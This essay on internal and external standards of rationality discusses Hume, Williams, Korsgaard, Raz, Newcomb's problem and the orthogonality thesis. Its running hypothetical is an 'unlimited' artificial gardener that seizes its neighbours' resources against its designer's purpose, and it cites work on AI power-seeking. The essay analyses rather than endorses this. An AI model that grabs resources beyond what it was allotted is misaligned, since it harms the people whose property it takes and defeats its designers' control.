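# Internal and external standards of rational success, and how they apply to AI systems

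## What it means for an agent to succeed

An agent is anything that pursues goals by acting, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. Judging how well an agent has done requires a standard of success. A standard is internal if it comes from the agent, usually from what it wants, and external if it comes from something else, such as morality, the wishes of whoever built the agent, or how much power the agent ends up with. Philosophers disagree about which of these standards are relevant to whether an agent is rational. The disagreement is much older than computers, but it now matters in practice because engineers who build artificial agents have to choose how to score and compare them.

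It is easy to confuse the question of whether anyone can take a given measurement with the question of whether a low result shows a failure in the agent's reason.

Two hypothetical artificial gardeners each work alone, with 1,000 units of resources available. Each unit lets a gardener tend 2 plots. The designer wanted at least 15 plots tended and nothing seized, and supplied 10 units for the job; the other 990 belong to the neighbours. The limited gardener wants tended plots but also wants never to hold more than 10 units, so it stops at 10 and tends 20 plots. The unlimited gardener wants only as many tended plots as it can get, so it takes all 1,000 units and tends 2,000 plots.

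| Standard | Limited gardener | Unlimited gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal | 20 of 20 plots possible within its limit (100%) | 2,000 of 2,000 plots possible (100%) |
| Plots tended | 20 (1% of the possible total) | 2,000 (100%) |
| Resources held | 10 units (1%) | 1,000 units (100%) |
| Designer's purpose | Met | Not met: enough plots, but 990 units seized |

The two gardeners do equally well by their own goals. The unlimited gardener does a hundred times better by plots or resources, but it fails by the designer's purpose, while the limited gardener passes. These are plain facts, and filling in the table takes no theory of rationality. Someone who concludes from the 1% that something is wrong with the limited gardener is relying on such a theory.

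A goal with no upper limit has no perfect score, so by convention the own-goal row divides what each gardener achieved by the most it could have achieved consistently with everything it wants. A tie at 100% therefore does not mean that the two gardeners did the same amount of anything. The limited gardener would have scored 60% if it had wasted water and tended only 12 plots with its 10 units. If it had taken an eleventh unit and tended 22 plots, it would have tended more plots but failed by its own goal, because it wants never to go over 10 units.

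### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Both gardeners want resources instrumentally, because they use units to tend plots. The limited gardener also has a final goal of never holding more than 10 units.

Staying at or under 10 units is one of the limited gardener's goals, not a means to another goal. A gardener that stopped at 10 because the neighbours punish hoarders would have no reason to keep the limit once the neighbours moved away.

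Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would share the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the similar claim that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, at least if they are good at choosing means. This claim allows for exceptions, likely including agents whose goal forbids gaining power.

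The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to one's ends. Both gardeners do this, so any criticism of either must rest on a further standard or on a correction to what that gardener wants.

### Which standards are on offer

Under the own-goal standard, an agent succeeds to the extent that it achieves the final goals it actually has, regardless of where they came from.

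The corrected-goal standard judges an agent by the goals it would have if it got rid of its false beliefs and deliberated soundly from its own motivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol is a bottle of gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic fits what she wants and believes. If her belief were corrected, she would drop the plan but still want a gin and tonic. The limited gardener's score depends on whether it would keep its limit after such a correction. If it had adopted the limit only because it wrongly believed that an eleventh unit would poison the soil, it would drop the limit, and by its corrected goal it would have tended 20 of a possible 2,000 plots. If the limit isn't based on a mistake, the gardener would keep it and still score 100%.

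Philosophers disagree about how much correction to allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), its entry on internal and external reasons, lists proposals that range from removing false beliefs, through faultless deliberation from the agent's existing motivations, to ideal virtue. Each step along this range makes the standard depend less on what the agent is actually like. Philosophers commonly classify a view that corrects the agent all the way to ideal virtue as external, with some justification.

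An outside yardstick is a measure of success that comes neither from the agent's own motivations nor from its being an agent. Independent value is one source of such measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button would achieve his goal, but on a theory that ties what people ought to do to independent value, he presumably ought not to press it. An assigned purpose, meaning what a designer, owner or user wants a system to do, is also an outside yardstick, whether or not the system shares it. So are how much influence an agent has and how long it survives.

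The same measurement can be internal for one agent and external for another. Counting plots is an internal standard for the unlimited gardener, which wants only plots, but an external one for the limited gardener, because it leaves out half of what that gardener wants.

A constitutive standard applies to something because of what it is. The usual example is chess. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains that someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but makes no effort towards checkmate is not really playing. Checkmate is therefore a measure of success for every chess player, whatever else she wants from the game. Constitutivists hold that agency is like chess in this respect, and that acting as such comes with an aim or a principle. Lavin (2017), in *Forms of Rational Agency*, contrasts two standards for dogs: a show imposes breed standards on them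 arbitrarily, whereas the vet's standard of health applies to a dog because of what it is.

A constitutive standard differs from both the agent's own goals and outside yardsticks. If the limited gardener had different goals, the own-goal standard would change with them, but a constitutive standard would stay the same because it covers all agents, whatever their goals. If a sprinkler on a timer replaced the gardener, outside yardsticks would still apply, since one could count the plots it waters or ask whether it does what its owner bought it for. A constitutive standard for agents would not apply, because a sprinkler is not an agent. A constitutive standard is also more closely tied to the agent than any outside yardstick is. On Katsafanas's definition, a constitutive aim of chess-playing is one that every instance of chess-playing has, and having it is part of what makes the activity chess.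 If acting has a constitutive aim in this sense, then anyone who acts already has that aim, whatever else they want.

### Having a reason and being coherent

The word "reason" has two senses that are easily confused. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is one for which somebody in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity may be a normative reason for it. If she is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a consideration in favour of the tax. Similarly, the limited gardener's motivating reason for leaving the eleventh unit alone is its limit, which leaves open whether there is a normative reason to leave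 that unit alone.

One possible reason to stop is that the unit belongs to a neighbour. Does that count against taking it even for the unlimited gardener, which cares only about plots? Bernard Williams's 1979 essay *Internal and external reasons* begins by observing that "A has a reason to" do something seems open to two interpretations. An internal reason is one that an agent has only because it connects with the agent's own motivations, while an external reason applies whatever those motivations are. If the neighbour's ownership gives the unlimited gardener a reason to stop, that reason is external.

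An agent is coherent when its attitudes and actions fit together, which is a separate matter from whether it has reasons of either sort for them. The clearest failure of coherence is to intend an end and believe that achieving it requires intending a certain means now, yet not intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to go to medical school and believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, but does not intend to take it. An observer can recognize this incoherence without knowing whether medicine would suit her or how good her chances are, but would need to know both to judge whether she has good reason to apply. Many philosophers now use "structural rationality" for coherence and "substantive rationality" for responding properly to normative reasons.

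Distinguishing internal from external standards blocks the inference that having an end gives one a reason to take the means. The inference rests on two premises: that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends, and that irrationality is a failure to respond to reasons. In Stephen Darwall's 1983 counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts it, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it would be odd to conclude that Jo has a strong reason to use the cleaver, as though people could create reasons for murder by deciding to commit it. Darwall's answer is that coherence is a separate requirement on how attitudes combine, and that it implies nothing about what there is reason to do. Jo could restore coherence by giving up the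 intention to kill Jay.

The same goes for the unlimited gardener. If it intended to tend 2,000 plots and saw that this required seizing the neighbours' units, but did not intend to seize them, it would be incoherent. That incoherence would not show that it had a reason to seize them. So the 100% that the unlimited gardener earns for pursuing its goal efficiently does not mean that its actions were justified.

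An agent can also fall short of its reasons while being coherent. In an example from John Broome, Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational for missing it. Partly because of such cases, Broome and some others reserve the word "rational" for coherence. Their opponents reply that rationality does require responding to reasons, but only to those that an agent's evidence makes available. It is debatable how much of this disagreement is about the word, since both sides accept that there are reasons and that people can fail to act on them. But the word matters in arguments about artificial agents. Someone who calls the unlimited gardener irrational for ignoring its neighbours' property may be making a claim about what there is reason to do, without implying that the gardener's thinking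 is confused.

### What a low score can show

When an agent scores low, we might judge that it is irrational, that it is bad in some other way, or merely that it scored low.

Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), distinguished irrationality from other kinds of badness. On her account, a person acts irrationally when he in some way defeats his own purposes. Someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules and ignores them need not be doing that, so he "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". The same is true of the unlimited gardener, which took 990 units from other people and served its own purposes perfectly by doing so. A philosopher who believes in external reasons will want to find fault with the gardener's practical reason too, but that philosopher needs an argument for those reasons, and the fact that the gardener harmed its neighbours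 is not enough.

The verdict people most often overlook is that an agent merely scores low. Derek Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity* (2017), distinguishes formal from authoritative normativity. Formal normativity belongs to "any standard one can meet or fall short of", including the rules of chess, ancient honour codes and the judging criteria of a beauty pageant. A person can ignore such a standard, even wilfully, without making any mistake. Ignoring an authoritative standard does involve a mistake or a defect, and Baker's candidates for such standards include morality, prudence and practical reason. He presents the contrast as intuitive rather than as a definition, and later gives reasons to doubt that any standard is authoritative. But even if we accept that some standards are authoritative, we can still ask what would make the number of plots or the number of units held one of them.

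A standard can apply to an agent whether or not the agent cares about it, and still give the agent no reason to follow it. Foot illustrates this with a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary does not withdraw the "should" on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and has no interest in his reputation there. The rule still applies to the member, but he may have no reason to follow it. Foot went on to argue that morality has no better claim to automatic authority than etiquette has. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the point about club rules does not depend on it.

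A high score does not settle what anyone should do about the thing that earned it. Luca Ferrero's entry on moral constitutivism in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) uses the example of a knife. The nature of a knife determines what makes it good as a knife, but people may have conclusive reason to destroy a perfect knife that someone is using as a weapon. Similarly, an agent could be superb at accumulating resources and still be one that its owner ought to switch off.

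So the limited gardener's 1% alone supports at most the mildest verdict. Calling the gardener irrational requires the further premise that reason requires every agent to hold resources or maximise plots. Similarly, the unlimited gardener may be rational even though it fails by the designer's purpose. The designer has a faulty product and the neighbours have a grievance, but the fault may lie entirely in the goal the designer built in, not in how the gardener pursues it.

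### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the recent interest in these distinctions comes from the orthogonality thesis, a claim about artificial minds. In Bostrom's version, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He says "almost" to allow for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to store a complicated goal, or one that urgently wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom leaves open whether full rationality requires more than intelligence in this sense.

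The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, points out that some formulations invite a much stronger reading, on which a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any set of motivations. This does not follow from the claim that such agents are possible. Some writers reject the thesis altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently linked to values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

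Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Both apply only to tractable goals, meaning goals that a capable agent could work out how to pursue. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, so no agent could be good at it. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more twisted, complicated or inefficient than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. Arbital's test is to imagine somebody offering an enormous payment for pursuing the goal. An agent that wanted the goal for its own sake could do at least as well as one that pursued it for the money.

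The limited gardener's goal easily passes the test. A competent person paid to tend as many plots as possible without ever holding more than 10 units will tend 20 plots. If the strong form is true, an agent can want exactly this for its own sake and do it equally well without being defective.

If the right standard for agents makes refusing power a defect in itself, then every agent with the limited gardener's goal is defective, even one that tends all 20 plots without a mistake. The strong form would then be false, because no agent free of defects could hold that goal, even though it is achievable. The weak form could still be true, because a defective agent is still an agent.

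Whether a standard has this effect depends on the kind of defect it identifies. Arbital presents the thesis as a description of possible minds, with no implication about which ends are justified. Only defects that hold an agent back would refute its strong form. Arbital's example is an agent that can keep wanting paperclips only because a flaw in its self-understanding stops it from noticing how pointless they are, and that flaw makes it less intelligent. The 1% in the table is not evidence of such a defect, because the paid gardener, who has no special attachment to the limit, would also tend 20 plots and score 1%. Measuring either agent against 2,000 plots changes the goal partway through the comparison.

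A critic of the strong form therefore has to show more than that an agent falls short of an external standard. Showing that the limited gardener ignores an external reason to gather more would reveal a failing, but perhaps not one that makes it worse at its job. An argument that a clear-sighted agent would, on reflection, give up the limit would count directly against the strong form. Even the weak form would be in trouble if seeking power were part of what it is to be an agent, since something without that aim would not be an agent, even a defective one, any more than the sprinkler is.

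## Humean instrumentalism: judging means but not ends

Humean instrumentalism is the view that we can use practical reason to judge means and coherence, but never final goals. If it is true, it is not irrational for the limited gardener to refuse an eleventh unit or for the unlimited gardener to want endless plots. The view is named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, though he may not have held it.

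### What Hume wrote

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that it would not be against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Nor would it be against reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he admitted was his own lesser good. He thought a passion was against reason only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that would not achieve their end.

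The second exception sounds like instrumentalism, but Hume's explanation of it suggests a different view. He held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, so it can assess beliefs, which represent the world, but not passions or intentions, which don't represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver heading for Memphis who wrongly believes that highway 95N goes there. For Hume, the driver's belief is unreasonable, but the intention to stay on the highway, strictly speaking, is not.

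Elijah Millgram's "Was Hume a Humean?" (1995) argues that he was not. Millgram reads Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, as does Korsgaard in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). If reason assesses only beliefs, then someone who knowingly ignores the means to her end makes no error of reason either. Hume's remark about the lesser good supports this reading, since the person he describes has no false belief and he still does not fault her. Kieran Setiya has argued against the sceptical interpretation.

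Whoever is right about Hume, the sceptical view is hard to accept. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He believes nothing false, yet he is plainly irrational. The driver, by contrast, has a false belief and a plan that fits it. An instrumentalist therefore has to recognise a kind of failure that Hume's theory of reason leaves out, in which a person's attitudes don't fit together.

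### Three Humean theses

Philosophers call at least three claims Humean. The table applies each to the unlimited gardener, which knows that the eleventh unit belongs to a neighbour.

| Thesis | Claim | The unlimited gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Humean theory of motivation | Belief alone never moves anyone to act; action also takes a desire | Knowing whose unit it is will not stop the gardener unless stopping serves something it wants |
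| Humean theory of reasons | What an agent has reason to do depends on what it desires | The neighbour's ownership is no reason to stop unless stopping serves something the gardener wants |
| Instrumentalism about rationality | The only principles of practical rationality concern means and coherence | Taking the unit is not irrational, whether or not there is a reason against it |

None of these entails either of the others. The theory of motivation is a psychological claim, and deriving the theory of reasons from it requires two more premises: that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it could move her to act, and that reasoning cannot produce a wholly new desire. A philosopher who rejects either premise can accept the psychology and still say that the gardener has a reason to stop. The theory of motivation doesn't entail instrumentalism either, because even if every action requires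 a desire, some desires might be irrational to have.

Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes instrumentalism about rationality from the Humean theory of reasons. Someone can accept instrumentalism and still reject the Humean theory. She might think that everyone has reason to relieve suffering, whatever their desires, but that a person who ignores this reason is callous but not irrational.

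Way shows that someone can accept the Humean theory of reasons and still reject instrumentalism. Wanting pleasure may give a person a reason to want friendship for its own sake, because caring about friends in that way is a means to pleasure. If she cannot care about friends in that way, she lacks a final goal that she has reason to have. If rationality includes responding to reasons, she can be criticized for her final goals, but only by appeal to something else she wants.

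Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, adds that the Humean theory of reasons is not a theory of rationality. A theory of rationality would have to distinguish between beliefs formed by sloppy thinking and beliefs formed by careful thinking. Hume and Williams both hold that a false belief can lead a person to act against reason, but neither makes this distinction.

The two theses can even conflict. If everyone ought to be coherent whatever they want, then at least one reason seems not to depend on anyone's desires. A Humean about reasons must either find a desire that all rational agents share and that coherence serves, or deny that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such.

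### Means-end coherence

An agent is means-end incoherent if, at the same time, it intends an end E, believes that it will achieve E only if it now intends a means M, and does not intend M. Weaker conditions would count people as incoherent when they have done nothing wrong. The agent must intend E, not merely want it. Someone can reasonably want both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film on its last night, even if she can't do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. The agent must also believe that M is necessary, since a traveller who intends to go to Alaska may decline to fly if she thinks she could go by sea. The belief must be about intending M, not just about M happening, since a dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will cause pain does not need to intend the pain. Finally, the belief must be about intending M now, since a new doctoral student who intends to graduate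 can leave the final paperwork out of her plans for years.

These conditions make incoherence much rarer than inactivity. Seeing an agent do nothing towards its goal for a long time is not enough to show that it is incoherent.

### Wide and narrow scope

Suppose that a student intends to pass a class and believes that she will pass only if she cheats in the exam, but does not intend to cheat. She is incoherent, and there are two accounts of what she ought to do about it:

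- **Narrow scope:** if she intends to pass and believes that cheating is necessary, then she ought to cheat.
- **Wide scope:** she ought to make it the case that, if she intends to pass and believes that cheating is necessary, she cheats.

On the narrow reading, the student can give herself an obligation to cheat simply by deciding to pass. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them find it absurd. On the wide reading, she ought to avoid a combination of attitudes. She can do this by cheating, giving up on passing, or ceasing to believe that cheating is necessary, and the requirement does not favour cheating over the other two.

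That neutrality also attracts criticism. Dropping a belief about means because it is inconvenient seems worse than dropping the goal. Schroeder (2005) argues in *Instrumental Mythology* that dropping the goal is also not equivalent to taking the means. It is like getting a promisee to release you from a promise, which escapes the obligation without fulfilling it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises a further objection about goals that an agent cannot change. If the student can give up neither her intention nor her belief, she can comply only by cheating. On the principle that we ought to take any necessary means to doing what we ought, it follows that she ought to cheat. The same argument would apply to an unlimited gardener whose designer had permanently fixed its goal. Defenders of the wide reading can reject that principle, or they can follow Michael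 Bratman, who ties the reason for coherence to the value of governing oneself and holds that this reason does not apply when an agent cannot revise its ends.

Instrumentalists have good reason to prefer the wide reading despite these problems. It lets them criticise a combination of attitudes without endorsing any goal.

### Expected utility

Coherence between intentions covers only cases where a means is strictly necessary. Most choices involve several possible means, each with some chance of working. Expected utility theory extends the own-goal standard to these choices. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which records how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over every way the world might be, of the probability of that state multiplied by the utility of the action's outcome in it:

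EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Suppose each gardener must choose between 8 units for certain and a sealed delivery that it cannot return. The delivery has a 90% chance of containing 10 units and a 10% chance of containing 11. The unlimited gardener's utility is the number of plots it tends. The limited gardener's utility is the same, except that going over the limit has a utility of −100.

| | 8 units for certain | Sealed delivery |
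|---|---|---|
| Limited gardener | 16 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8 |
| Unlimited gardener | 16 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 22 = 20.2 |

The limited gardener should take the 8 units, and the unlimited gardener should take the delivery. If the limited gardener took the delivery and it happened to contain 10 units, the gardener would stay within its limit and tend four more plots than with the safe 8 units, but it would still have chosen badly.

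John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few conditions can be described by a utility function of this kind. The agent must be able to rank any two options, for instance, and its rankings must not run in a circle. None of the conditions concerns what the agent wants, so a person who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch her finger can satisfy all of them. The zero point and unit of each scale are also arbitrary, so one gardener's 20.2 and the other's 16 do not show that the first is doing better.

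One of the conditions, continuity, does constrain the limited gardener. With a penalty of −100, it would accept the delivery if the chance of an eleventh unit were below 1 in 30. A gardener that refused any risk of breaking its limit, however small, would violate continuity, and no finite penalty could represent its preferences. It is debatable whether violating continuity is irrational, and some versions of the theory do without it.

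The theory still allows many criticisms of an agent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a penny for each swap and end up with what she started with, three pence poorer. An agent can also plan badly, by ignoring information it could easily get or by starting a plan it could foresee abandoning halfway.

But even the ban on circular preferences may require a judgement about ends. In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), Broome describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice denies that these preferences are circular. He says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If any difference may count, nobody's preferences are ever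 circular. Broome argues that to call anyone's preferences circular, we need to say that some differences do not justify a preference, which limits what people may rationally want. A Humean can reply that the outcomes differ if Maurice really cares about the difference. That reply keeps ends beyond criticism, but it means that many apparently circular preferences are not irrational.

### Newcomb's problem

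In a single case, being rational is clearly not the same as doing well by one's own goal, as the lucky choice of the sealed delivery shows. Success also depends on skill. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that clumsy people achieve fewer of their ends without being any less rational. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, also challenges the expectation that rational choosers do better on average than irrational ones with the same skills and opportunities.

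An agent that wants only money faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

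| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers average 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while two-boxers average 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theorists calculate expected utility using the probability of each outcome given the agent's choice, so they recommend taking one box. Causal decision theorists consider only what the choice would cause, so they recommend taking both.

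One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. David Lewis's "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) answers that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million. By the time they chose, the closed box was almost always empty, and they took all the money there was. On Lewis's view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor put the million in the box for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis did not expect this to convince one-boxers, and he accepted that each side could consistently maintain its position.

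The own-goal standard does not settle whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem, because "the most the agent could have achieved" is ambiguous. Given what is in the boxes, a typical two-boxer gets $1,000 out of a possible $1,000, or 100%, while a typical one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind and scores 99.9%. If we instead compare the result with what the agent would have got if it had always been disposed to take one box, the typical two-boxer scores 0.1%. Both measures are internal standards, because both use the agent's own goal.

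Two-boxers can also agree that anyone who has the chance before the prediction should make herself a one-boxer, since doing so would cause the million to be in the box. On their view, it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Achieving one's own goal is therefore good evidence of rationality in ordinary cases, but equating the two takes a side in an open dispute.

### Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle needs company

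Instrumentalists tend to find it obvious that rationality requires people to take the means to their ends, and to ask for a justification of any further requirement. Korsgaard asks what justifies the means-end requirement itself.

Her argument starts from the idea that a norm must be possible to violate. If a person's end is whatever they want most, and their actions show what they want most, then they never fail to pursue their ends. On this view, a student who means to study but watches television wanted television more. The student can have failed only if studying was her end even while she wanted something else more.

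Korsgaard explains the difference by saying that willing an end "just is committing yourself to realizing the end" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the fact that someone is going to pursue an end implies nothing about what she ought to do. She must have some reason to pursue the end before she can be required to take the means. Korsgaard concludes that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are themselves required. She went on to look for those ends in the nature of agency, which is a constitutivist approach.

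A Humean can accept much of this. Way notes that if reasons for means come only from reasons for ends, the instrumental principle cannot be the only principle, and instrumentalism is false. The Humean theory of reasons could still be true, because wanting something for its own sake may give a person a reason to pursue it. An instrumentalist can instead rely on the wide-scope requirement, which concerns combinations of attitudes and does not assume that any end is worth pursuing.

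An example from Way also suggests that the pressure to take the means to an end does not depend on the end's worth. A man decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. He seems irrational if he then does nothing about it, even though he thinks he has no good reason to go ahead.

A more radical Humean reply denies that any instrumental norm holds independently of desire. *Against All Reason* sets two tests for such a norm: it must be reasonable to expect agents to follow it, and they must be able to violate it. The paper argues that no interpretation of the norm passes both. This answers Korsgaard's challenge, since a norm that does not exist needs no foundation. The drawback is that the man on the windowsill no longer violates any norm that holds independently of his desires.

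James Dreier also defended the special status of instrumental rationality, using a story by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Giving him the rule of inference as an extra premise does not help, because he will not apply that either. Similarly, someone who never connects means with ends would gain nothing from adopting "be instrumentally rational" as another end. Dreier concluded that nobody can have practical reasons without instrumental rationality, and that all reasons are ultimately instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the second conclusion on the grounds that an ability may be necessary for responding to reasons without determining which reasons there are.

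Korsgaard's argument is strongest against instrumentalists who take the authority of their principle for granted. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that there are some ends agents have reason to pursue. It would take a separate argument to show that acquiring resources is one of them.

### Raz and the myth of instrumental rationality

Korsgaard thought the instrumental principle needed support from other norms, but Joseph Raz denied that there was any such principle. He argued that reasons for taking means come from the value of what the means lead to, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old, but she still has a reason to buy food. Someone who makes murder his goal does not thereby gain a reason to buy poison.

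Raz still had to explain what is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but never intends to make one. He says she is malfunctioning, because her failure shows a defect in her ability to carry things through, even if she would be better off without the car.

Raz then denied that this defect belongs specifically to reasoning about means. A teacher who believes he should care about teaching well may fail to care, through weakness of will. Another may care but, through the same weakness, fail to write the comments on essays that he thinks good teaching requires. Only the second fails to take the means to an end, but Raz judged both failures by the same standard. He concluded that there is no distinct instrumental rationality, only rationality in general, which sometimes fails when people need to take the means to their ends.

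Schroeder defended the claim that having an end always gives a person some reason to take the means. Examples like the poisoner seem to refute this claim, but Schroeder argued that our intuitions about very weak reasons are unreliable. For example, the claim that you have a reason to eat your car sounds false. It sounds a little less false once you learn that the car contains your recommended daily iron, and less false still once the speaker admits that this is about as poor as reasons get. The poisoner's reason might likewise be real but so weak that mentioning it is misleading.

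Schroeder also tried to turn Raz's premises against him. Raz held that a reason to do something is a reason to do it in any one of the ways it can be done. Schroeder argued that if there is any reason to function properly, and taking the means to one's ends is a way of functioning properly, there is a reason to take the means.

In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz replied that a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Hearing is worth having even though some sounds are not worth hearing, and there is nothing good about a murderer planning efficiently. He also asked how an intention could create a reason. A tree's leaning north gives him no reason to go north, and he did not see why his intending to go there should give him one.

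Sobel challenged a different part of Raz's case, arguing that if the same weakness undermines both a person's choice of means and her adoption of the ends she recommends to herself, we can widen the notion of instrumental rationality to cover both instead of abandoning it. He compared instrumental rationality to validity in logic. People who disagree about whether an argument's premises are true can usually agree about whether its conclusion follows. Similarly, people who disagree about what is worth wanting can agree that someone has failed by her own standards.

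Raz dismissed this as playing with words, and objected that a ditherer has made no recommendation to himself that he could then ignore. He also offered a new argument. A smoker who wants to quit and believes that stopping outright is the only way is not yet irrational if he is still working up the nerve to decide on it. Believing that something is the means to his end is therefore not enough to determine when he must intend it, and other standards of good thinking have to determine that.

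The smoker does not violate the exact definition of means-end coherence, because he need not believe that he must form the intention now. But Raz is right that the definition leaves largely open how long a sensible person would wait. Sobel's comparison matters more for assessing an agent from outside, because even if the agent uses the same abilities to choose means and ends, an observer can often tell, without judging the end, that the agent has bungled the means. Raz's argument that ends do not create reasons threatens the Humean theory of reasons more than it threatens instrumentalism about rationality.

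### What an instrumentalist can say from outside

An instrumentalist can criticise the limited gardener in many ways. If it wastes water and tends only 12 plots when it could easily have tended 20, it has chosen poor means. If it intends to tend all 20 and believes that it must now set out to fetch the tenth unit, but does not intend to do so, it is incoherent. If it intends to tend 30 plots and also intends never to hold more than 10 units, while knowing that each unit covers only 2 plots, its intentions conflict. The critic can then say that the gardener must drop one of them, but not which one. The critic can also point out that the limit rests on a false belief about poisoned soil, and Williams built a more refined version of the Humean view around such corrections.

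An instrumentalist cannot call the limit itself irrational, or say that tending 1% of the possible plots shows a failure of reason. They also cannot call goals irrational for looking senseless, such as counting blades of grass, and these are the hardest cases for the view. The same applies to the unlimited gardener. An instrumentalist may call it dangerous and help the neighbours to switch it off, but cannot call it irrational for wanting so many plots.

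All of these verdicts depend on knowing the agent's goal. A gardener that stops at 10 units and tends 20 plots may be succeeding at a limited goal or failing at an unlimited one. A judge who infers the goal entirely from what the gardener does will find that it always succeeds, which is the problem Korsgaard raised about ends and conduct. If the judge instead assumes that the gardener wants as many plots as possible, the score may have nothing to do with what the gardener wants. Offering the gardener a free eleventh unit would give better evidence. A gardener that wanted more plots but had failed to get the resources would take it, while one with the limit as a final goal would refuse.

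## Internal reasons: the agent's goals corrected for error

Offering the limited gardener a free eleventh unit would show whether it wants to keep its limit, but not whether it would still want to if it knew more. A gardener would also refuse the offer if it wrongly believed that an eleventh unit would poison the soil. Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* is the best-known attempt to correct for such mistakes while still starting from what the agent wants.

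### The motivational set

Williams begins with a model he calls "sub-Humean", on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of her desires. He thinks this model is too simple, and one of his changes is to replace desires with the agent's "subjective motivational set", or S. S can contain desires, but also dispositions to value things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects the agent is committed to. None of these has to be selfish. The limited gardener's S contains its wish for tended plots and its commitment to never holding more than 10 units.

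An agent has an internal reason only if its S contains something suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so Williams need not say that every odd craving gives a person a reason.

An agent can also have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it. The limited gardener wants tended plots, so Williams can allow that it has some reason to take an eleventh unit. Its limit gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

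### Correcting for false belief

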